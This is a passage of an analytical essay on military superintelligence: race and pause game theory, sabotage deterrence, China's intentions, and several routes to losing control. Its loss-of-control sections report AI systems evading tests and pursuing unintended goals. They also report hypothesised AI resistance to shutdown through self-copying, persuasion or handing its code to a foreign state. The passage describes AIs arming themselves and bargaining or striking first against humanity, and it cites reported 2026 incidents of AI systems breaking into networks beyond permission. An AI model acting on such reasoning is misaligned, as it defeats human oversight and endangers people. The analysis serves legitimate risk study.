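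The model leaves out a good deal, including repeated choices and negotiation between teams. At maximum enmity, teams also consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. That assumption is doubtful if the disaster is human extinction, since most governments would presumably prefer defeat.

### When a pause would be rational

The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. Two states get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 points instead of 3. A 2026 RAND study found that the United States and China could face this dilemma over AGI.

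In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute the 4 points. They argue that a race for superintelligence defeats itself. States would race because they believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but the same belief gives them good reason to go to war before a rival wins. Haste also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its superintelligence, and with it the advantage.

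Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2.5. Each state then does best by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back. This is a trust dilemma, in which both prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back. The argument applies only to leaders who take both dangers seriously. A president who believed in the military advantage, trusted American engineers to keep control, and did not expect China to attack would still value racing alone at 4 points.

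*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before a pause serves a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth $-C$ to both. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

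The 15 per cent figure is an assumption based loosely on surveys. In one survey, 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Median estimates for extinction itself were often around 5 per cent.

If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)L - 1$$

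Here $s = 0.85$ is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, and $L$ is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. $\sigma$ measures technological uncertainty, and $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant, not enmity. For two evenly matched states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1.6, which means the drop from total defeat to catastrophe is about 1.6 times as large as the gain from total defeat to victory. With the same values, a second formula gives a threshold of about 8.9 for pausing even if the rival races.

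These thresholds produce four "strategic worlds":

- Preemption: below 1.6, both states race because each fears defeat more than catastrophe.
- Trust: between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it does not.
- Safe Harmony: above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.
- Subversion: if one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. With $C = 2$, this happens if the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning at equal speed.

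More uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

The model supports a careful slowdown better than a moratorium. In the model, a state that "pauses" can still develop superintelligence first and win safely, whereas a real moratorium would stop it from trying. The result also depends on the 15 per cent risk. If the risk were 5 per cent, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9, even though racing would then bring a smaller gain in speed.

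Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed. Most of their examples date from 2023 and 2024, before the US government titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much bleaker model, in which states race however large the catastrophe might be. One possible reason is that a state gains no protection by holding back if its rival is certain to deploy a dangerous system anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, holding back does protect a state, because it might still win with a safe system. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root also found that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Whether fear of catastrophe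 restrains a state therefore depends on whether holding back would make the catastrophe less likely.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that a faster race could make relations steadier. In her view, the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. States can count missiles by satellite, but much AI progress is hidden in code and data. States that cannot tell whether a rival's programme is defensive tend to assume the worst. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

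A quicker arrival of AGI would shorten the period of uncertainty. Kreps also expects AGI to help leaders by simulating how a rival might react to sanctions or a blockade. Her argument depends on governments being open enough to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power each side uses.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. In 2025, outside testers typically had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change, but notes that companies still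 released models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

Brundage has the stronger case on accidents, because he can point to companies that already behave this way. His examples are commercial, but a government that feared for its survival would have even more reason to hurry. When Kreps wrote, she expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner, so the uncertain period may be short anyway, and governments may have less time to arrange the openness she wants.

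That openness could also do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close a rival is encourages teams to cut back on safety, and Kreps's test results would give them that information. States might do better to be open about their precautions and their plans for using AI than about their progress.

### Whether China is racing

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme to get AGI first, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Leading American AI companies use similar language about China. It is less clear that China is also racing to get AGI first.

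In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this in arguing that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The roadmap is some evidence that China is pursuing superintelligence, but one company's plans do not show what the Chinese government intends. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and sets no date for superintelligence.

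Chinese leaders may also doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Delaney reports in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that more influential people in China than in the United States are sceptical of this. China also has less computing power. Mueller suggests it might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies pay for breakthroughs, then copying the results and putting them to better use. In that case China would have good reason to spy on American AI projects but little reason to attack them.

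In mid-2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, although rhetoric was moving towards one. The public evidence still fits a contest over technology and markets better than a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first. A secret programme is possible, and Chinese policy could change quickly if American progress began to look like a military threat.

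A government that wrongly believes it is in a race can start one. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued. An American government that is sure China is racing will speed up its own work, which gives China a reason to do the same.

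### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence could prevent a dangerous race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. It works as follows:

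1. A state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence.
2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the system it could dominate them, and if it loses control the system could endanger everyone.
3. The rivals detect the project through espionage and threaten to sabotage it. They could start by secretly disrupting the computing runs that train the AI, and could go as far as bombing data centres.
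4. The state expects to lose its investment, so it gives up the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centres are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

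Sabotage deterrence requires a state to act before any harm occurs, based on what it thinks a rival's research will lead to. Nuclear deterrence does not have this weakness, because a nuclear power threatens to respond after an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else.

Delaney divides the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates how likely each is. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that China then uses sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow the race.

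Critics doubt that China would notice in time. A sudden improvement in algorithms could surprise it, as could success with language models that its experts had dismissed. The United States could also spread its AI training across many sites or move it underground. Delaney replies that AI progress has been fairly steady, that American companies are poorly protected against spies, and that most of the computing power is still in a few large data centres. This reply is reasonable for the next few years, but it would weaken if the United States spent heavily on hiding and protecting its projects.

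It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that improves itself, but companies already use AI in their research, and it is gradually doing more of the work. The United States could keep adding slightly larger data centres without ever giving China an obvious reason to act. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. China could also start with minor sabotage to show what it will not tolerate. But the United States might mistake the sabotage for ordinary spying or a technical fault, and so not learn where China's limits are.

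The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. American data centres also serve the economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to delay one AI project might look like the start of a war. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate, and thinks it might offer to slow its own AI work in return. This approach may fail if leaders are unwilling to look weak. History also gives some reason to doubt that China would attack at all. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

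The plan's security goals also conflict. Delaney notes that a government that wanted to keep sabotage possible would avoid the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into its projects and disrupt them without bombs. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep the weights of advanced models away from terrorists. It would be hard to keep a well-funded criminal group out of a data centre that Chinese intelligence could enter.

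Others want to reduce the danger without threatening attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to damage and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in AI. A data centre that can survive an attack is a less attractive target, and most protection of this kind does not threaten anyone else. But it would also make the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent.

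### How a leader could show restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest explain why the obvious methods are weak. A public promise works only if the penalty for breaking it would outweigh the value of domination. Spending money to show good faith also fails, because an aggressive government would also be willing to pay to avoid an attack while it built its superintelligence.

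They propose combining several measures. The first few would need no new technology:

- Developers could train AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help overthrow their governments.
- Congress could require earlier and wider notice of covert operations and of secret weapons developed with AI.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint and adopt a policy against disarming first strikes, including non-nuclear ones.

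Restrictions on military AI might not reassure a rival. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers have forbidden, and a rival could not easily rule out that a secret data centre held an unrestricted model. New rules for AI weapons might also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

Stronger measures are much more speculative. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that cannot be used for a first strike, such as missiles that switch themselves off over a rival's territory. But it might recapture the chips or secretly build ordinary missiles too. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much control.

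Imperfect restraint can be enough to prevent a war. In the earlier example, B attacks only if it is more than 60 per cent sure of subjection. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that a decisive advantage is possible, 90 per cent sure that A would get it, and 90 per cent sure that A would then use it against B. The chance of all three is 73 per cent, so B attacks. If A's measures reduce only the last figure to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to 49 per cent and B waits. A's promise may only have to last a few years, if B expects to catch up by then.

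## How control over a military superintelligence could be lost

Earlier wars offer no close precedent for a weapon that becomes the adversary, though armies have often had weapons that could hurt their own side. Carthaginian war elephants sometimes panicked and trampled friendly troops, so their drivers carried a chisel and mallet to kill them. Armed men have also turned on their employers. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the Roman emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. But the elephants could not plan, and the guards needed food and feared punishment. A superintelligent weapon could plan better than the people trying to stop it and might have none of the guards' weaknesses.

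For commanders to lose control of a military superintelligence, they would first have to give it real authority. It would then have to pursue aims they did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it.

### Giving AI authority to act

Some military thinkers want AI to have that authority, or at least think it will. Gerras and Hill (2024) made the case in a three-part series for the US Army War College. People who want to keep humans in command often appeal to intuition, an experienced officer's feel for a situation that no rule captures. According to War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, Gerras and Hill replied that human intuition has limits and is not indispensable, even if everyone wishes it were, and that AI could surpass it as the battlefield becomes more automated. They thought the rise of "empowered" military AI was inevitable.

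Competition strengthens their case. If one side waits for a human to approve each move and the other does not, the slower side may lose before a human approves anything. Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* includes an English version of a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959) that describes where this could lead. A character explains that once two superpowers have perfected their weapons, only the general staff's brain is left to improve, so each side builds a strategic computer. A computer that calculates ten moves ahead beats one that calculates eight, so each computer needs more data, and then a say in how much steel the country makes. If parliament stops to debate the cost, the enemy gains the lead, so parliament has to give up its vote.

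Two military AIs could also start a war faster than anyone could stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden fall in American share prices. They think a stable standoff between such AIs could turn into escalating cyberattacks within minutes or even milliseconds.

Other teachers at the War College disagree with Gerras and Hill. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf draw on many war games to argue that AI is good at processing data but cannot master command. They worry that machines will rush people into decisions that are efficient on the battlefield but disastrous for the war as a whole. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments at the college to question whether language models are ready to make staff decisions on their own.

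These objections are convincing for present systems, but they weaken as AI improves, since a superintelligence would by definition have better judgement than any general. Gerras and Hill's case has a different gap, which is that excellent performance would be a good reason to trust an AI's competence but would not show what the AI was trying to achieve.

### Goals that differ from those intended

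Developers train a modern AI by rewarding results that stand in for what they want, rather than by writing its goals into code. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains two ways this can fail. The AI may earn the reward in a way nobody intended. Or, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour, it may behave well in training for the wrong reason and then act differently in the field.

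In 2023 the US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton gave a military example. News outlets reported it as a real simulation, but Hamilton then said it was a thought experiment. In it, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it to hold fire, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The example illustrates the problem well, but it is not evidence that a drone has behaved this way.

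Military training could make the problem worse. A company can try to train deception out of a chatbot, whereas an armed force would want its AI to mislead enemies, hide its plans and anticipate countermeasures. The AI could use the same skills on its supervisors. It would also learn to treat some people as targets, and the definition of an enemy could be wrong or too broad. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that two rival AIs, each built to destroy everyone on the other side, would together target all of humanity.

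Testing would be harder too. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A government also cannot observe how its AI would behave in a world war before one begins. Secrecy would prevent many researchers who might spot a fault from examining the system.

Armed forces have strong reasons to want obedient weapons, and long experience of testing them. But a commander would probably notice an AI that performed badly much sooner than one that performed very well because doing so served its own goals. In a 2023 review of the evidence, Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

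### Resistance to shutdown

An AI could resist being switched off without fearing death, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if the system pursuing it stops running. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would therefore share some subgoals, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, an idea now known as instrumental convergence. In March 2025, a witness from RAND warned the US Congress that a misaligned AGI might resist being turned off, according to The Washington Times (2025).

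Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could resist control by spreading copies of itself, persuading its operators to leave it running, or breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It could also send its code to a foreign government that had little to lose and promise that government world domination. In an arms race, such a government might well accept.

Military needs also make a reliable off switch harder to build and harder to use. Engineers want a military system to keep running when the enemy jams its communications, cuts its power and bombs its bases. An AI that could survive all this could probably survive its owner's attempts to disable it. The enemy might also exploit an off switch, so designers have a reason to make it hard to reach. In wartime, leaders who suspected a fault might have to choose between an AI they could not trust and no defence.

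### The drive to militarise

The danger might arise even if no army builds the system. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a self-improving AI would tend to arm itself whatever its final goal, even a kind one. An AI that wanted to protect everyone on Earth would have to stop its creators, governments, competing research teams and other AIs from switching it off, changing its goals or building a rival. It would therefore need some means to defeat them.

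How violent this became would depend on how many rivals the AI had and how quickly it improved. If $n$ teams are each equally likely to succeed at any moment during a period $T$, the average gap between the first success and the second is

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

In Turchin and Denkenberger's example of 1,000 teams and a period of one year, the gap is just under nine hours. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. With ten teams, the gap would be 33 days.

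If the first AI could become unbeatable before rivals caught up, it might disarm everyone else without killing anybody. Otherwise, several AIs of similar strength would face each other and put more effort into destructive weapons. An early AI would also be short of time and might settle for crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple biological weapon. If it then crashed, its weapons might keep operating. On this argument, a slower intelligence explosion would be more violent. If Ord is right that each round of improvement takes time, the military danger is therefore greater in this respect, even though a sudden takeover is less likely.

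Turchin and Denkenberger also think a military project would have a head start. An AI that rebelled early would have to escape from its owners and improve itself at the same time. If its owners wanted world power, it could instead use the money and computers they gave it, then turn on them after they had won. The owners could therefore learn very little from years of obedience about what the AI would do later.

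The argument shows that an AI could have a reason to arm itself, but it does not establish Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that military AI is almost inevitable. They define militarisation very broadly, to include any means of changing an opponent's will without negotiation. The argument also depends on whether the AI's goal is open-ended, since an AI that wanted only to finish one task might have no use for global power. They answer that such an AI would lose to more ambitious ones, but this assumes that ambitious rivals exist and that nobody restrains them. Weak actors can also survive without weapons if stronger ones protect them; Costa Rica, for example, has had no army since 1948.

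### War as a failure to bargain

Even a well-armed AI might prefer a deal to a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein starts from the fact that war destroys some of what both sides want. Suppose an AI would win a war against humanity with probability $p$, and the war would destroy a share $d$ of everything at stake. The AI's expected share from fighting is then $p(1-d)$, and humanity's is $(1-p)(1-d)$. If $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, each side can expect 40% of what was at stake, so both would do better with any deal that gave each more than 40%.

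A deal can work only if the two sides roughly agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance and humans think they have a 70 per cent chance. The AI will demand at least 0.64 of the total and the humans at least 0.56, which adds up to more than there is to share. Goldstein considers such disagreements especially likely because people cannot tell from test scores who would win a war, have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions. Some people might also refuse to believe that a tool could beat them. If humans were certain of victory, they would demand 0.8, and an AI that gave itself more than a 25 per cent chance would expect to do better by fighting.

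Rapid progress in AI creates the same commitment problem between humanity and an AI as it does between states. Suppose they bargain in two rounds, each over stakes worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps the winnings in both. War destroys a fifth of the stakes. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 90 per cent chance later. War now is therefore worth 0.56 per round to humanity, or 1.12 in total. If humanity waits, the AI could offer it everything in the first round but would need to offer only 0.08 in the second, for a total of 1.08. Humanity does better to attack now, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first.

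An off switch is hard to bargain over for the same reason. Whichever side concedes, whether the AI by accepting the switch or humans by giving it up, becomes weaker in every later dispute.

Once a war began, it might also be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the other will too. Human enemies have often gained that confidence from obvious lines that both sides recognise, such as a river, a border or the use of nuclear weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres might stand in the middle of human cities.

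Goldstein limits the model to AI with roughly human-level power, because a superintelligence might have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. The model therefore applies to the period before superintelligence, which could be short.

It also treats humanity and AI as two sides, but a war between governments, each with its own AI, might be more likely. Goldstein replies that AIs could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign without a government of their own. That answers the worry that AIs could not organise to fight, but people might still fight on both sides.

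The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers the possibility that advanced AIs could avoid conflict by revealing their intentions and making binding commitments, but adds that they could still commit to incompatible demands. Humans would find it harder to reveal their intentions this way because they cannot open their own minds for inspection. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an AI could show a rival fake code.

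Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic private-law rights so that they could gain more from trade than from violence, but say this is not a complete solution. These measures fit military AI poorly because governments hide what their weapons can do, which makes misjudgement more likely, and because a military AI might know its owner's war plans in detail.

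### Cyber agents that copy themselves

Arguments about superintelligence often leave out how an AI would do damage. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe a danger that doesn't require superintelligence, from software that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They compared existing AI tools with a standard seven-stage description of a cyberattack, which runs from gathering information to the final theft or sabotage. They found that AI could already do, or nearly do, every stage but the last on its own. The software still lacked a reliable planner to direct its other parts.

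States have reasons to build such agents and use them against electricity, water and fuel supplies, since threatening these supplies gives an attacker leverage. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the country's government. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into using these agents before testing them properly.

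A drone that goes out of control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software can copy itself. An agent could divide its parts among computers in many countries and keep spare copies. Defenders could not be sure they had found every part, and any they missed could replace the ones they removed.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that network traffic follows clear rules, and that two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice such large files moving, but thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without prompt detection. The third is that states could agree on a ban, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing one because revealing a cyberweapon usually makes it useless.

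The 2017 attacks also give some reason for hope. A security researcher largely halted WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked. A more capable agent might not have such an obvious flaw, but unlike a simple program, it would depend on a large AI model that needs powerful chips and runs slowly when split across distant computers. Dubber and Lazar accept this limitation but call it an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent.

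Even a successful cyberattack on infrastructure would be more likely to cause a global catastrophe than human extinction. Power cuts and water shortages could kill a great many people, but engineers could rebuild networks with the help of manual controls and paper records.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which assumes that an AI wants to cause human extinction and asks whether it could succeed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate.

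Nuclear weapons did not qualify as an extinction threat, even in a scenario where an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

Disease was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The team could not show that this was likely, but could not rule it out.

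Geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study called this a true extinction threat but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

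The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it.

Military use could give a superintelligent AI much of what it would need to kill everyone. Armed forces might connect an AI to weapons and factories, keep the AI's work secret and build robots that need few people to run them. RAND has warned that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. No government would knowingly give its AI the objective of killing everyone, including its own people, so that objective would have to come from a failure of training or from the AI's own plans.

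Critics of the study reply that an AI would not need to kill everyone quickly. Conquerors usually win by making resistance seem hopeless. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered within a day. An AI that gained control in a similar way could keep people alive while it needed them, build robots to replace them, and decide their fate decades later. An AI that cared only about its own industry might also cause extinction without aiming to, by heating or poisoning the planet.

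Rotterdam is an imperfect comparison, because German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands and were there to occupy it. The occupation also ended after five years, with the help of foreign armies. An AI would have to control the whole world and keep control until it had replaced human workers. But the reply does describe an outcome that RAND's question about extinction leaves out. Permanent rule by an AI would be a lock-in, so evidence that extinction is difficult does not show that existential risk is low. The study also considered only three known methods, and a superintelligence might find others.

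### What the 2026 incidents show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins in which their AI systems went well beyond what the developers had allowed. OpenAI's systems had entered the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI and METR both published investigations in August. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face case as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. This makes unintended goals a practical problem in advanced systems, whether or not superintelligence is built.

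Safety tests have found other warning signs. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception, self-preservation and the ability of an AI to copy itself without help. It says experts disagree about which abilities would lead to a loss of control.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The summer's break-ins, which came after the Safety Report, show that access to real-world systems is already less of an obstacle. But a military takeover would be far harder than breaking into a company to do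 better at a task, because an AI would have to gain control of well-defended weapons, keep its plans hidden from people looking for them, and hold on to power after people fought back.

That distance could shrink if governments gave similar systems military authority, because an AI that already had access to weapons and command networks would not have to break into them. The public learned about the 2026 incidents because the companies disclosed them and outsiders investigated, neither of which is likely in a classified programme.

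## Whether the risk forms a class of its own

Losing control of an AI looks very different from losing a war, but a nuclear crisis that begins with a false report looks much like the crises of the Cold War. Anyone who claims that military superintelligence is a threat of its own kind has to show that loss of control and this kind of nuclear crisis belong in the same class.

### What a class of threats is for

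Classifying a threat can help people estimate its danger from comparable cases, identify which institution is responsible for it, and narrow down the remedies. Doctors similarly distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia, even when the symptoms are the same, because antibiotics work only against bacteria.

A class can also be clear but useless. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI risks by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, gives the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every risk would belong to exactly one of two groups, but nobody would learn anything from it. Critch and Russell consider a classification useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful measures.

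The established risks closest to military superintelligence are war between nuclear-armed states and loss of control over non-military AI. To form a class of its own, the risk from military superintelligence should differ from both in ways that affect how it is estimated, who is responsible for it or how it can be reduced. Its four mechanisms should also have more in common with each other than with those two risks. Novelty alone is not enough, because every weapon is new in some respect.

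### Six tests

Six questions cover most of what could set the danger apart:

- Cause: What sets the catastrophe in motion?
- Adversary: Who or what would people have to stop?
- Deterrence: Can a threat of retaliation hold the adversary back?
- Recovery: Could the survivors or the losing side rebuild and regain their freedom?
- Past frequency: Do records of earlier wars and crises help to estimate the chance?
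- Remedies: Do the measures against it differ from those against ordinary war?

Here are the answers for each mechanism, compared with war between nuclear-armed states as it exists today:

| Test | Escalation to nuclear war | Domination by one state | Races and preventive war | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Same: bad information and haste | Partly new: an old ambition with new means | Same: fear of a rival | New: goals nobody intended |
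| Adversary | Same: another state | Same: another state | Same: another state | New: an AI system |
| Deterrence | Same: works unless leaders are misinformed or desperate | Partly new: fails if one side can disarm the other | Partly new: has to work before any attack | New: little to threaten |
| Recovery | Same: likely for humanity, at terrible cost | New: the victor could prevent it | Partly new: depends on how the race ends | New: the AI could prevent it |
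| Past frequency | Same: false alarms and near misses | Partly new: many empires, none worldwide | Same: many arms races and preventive wars | New: no cases |
| Remedies | Same, with a few additions | Partly new: limits on the victor's power | Partly new: harder to verify | New: safe goals and reliable shutdown |
| Verdict | Ordinary nuclear risk, made worse | Between war and something new | An old danger with higher stakes | Different in kind from war |

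Escalation fits easily among existing nuclear dangers. AI can supply false information in new ways, as the chatbot in the ship case did, but a human leader would still decide whether to fire missiles at another state. Most remedies are old ones, such as second checks on warnings and hotlines between governments. Labels on AI-generated reports are a useful addition, but they hardly justify treating escalation as a separate class of risk.

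Fear of a rival has also driven arms races for centuries, and leaders have accepted terrible risks in them. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) imagine a leader facing a similar choice about military AI. The leader believes that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.

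Suppose that loss of control means extinction and that more autonomy would otherwise guarantee victory. If the leader counts defeat as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of $E$, the gamble looks worthwhile when

$$0.1E < 0.99$$

so when $E$ is below 9.9. A leader who sees defeat as an existential threat, in the security sense, might set $E$ at 1 or 2. For anyone who counts everyone alive and all later generations, it would be far above 9.9. The leader's reasoning is old, but more depends on the outcome.

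AI arms races are also harder to stop by agreement than missile races, because AI is harder to count. *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, because if one country starts to build them, others have a reason to follow. But an agreement between the United States and China might be enough for as long as other countries remained well behind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and it limited missile defences for thirty years because no other country mattered nearly as much.

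Domination is harder to classify. Conquerors have wanted to rule the world since antiquity, and people resisting one who used superintelligent AI would still face a human government. Unlike past conquests, though, this one might be impossible for any later generation to undo. Past empires are therefore a poor guide, since they all fell or at least never covered the world.

Loss of control is new on all six tests in the table, but this is weaker evidence than six independent findings would be. Most of the results follow from one very large difference from ordinary war, which is that the adversary is an AI. An AI may have no cities or harvests to threaten, diplomacy may not work on it, and there are no past wars against one to study.

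The column would look almost the same if the AI had nothing to do with an army. Suppose a drug company built a superintelligence to design medicines and it escaped. The danger would again come from goals nobody intended, deterrence would be of just as little use, and engineers would need the same safety methods. An army adds weapons, secrecy and authority, which make a catastrophe more likely and perhaps quicker but do not change what kind of catastrophe it is.

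### Two direct answers

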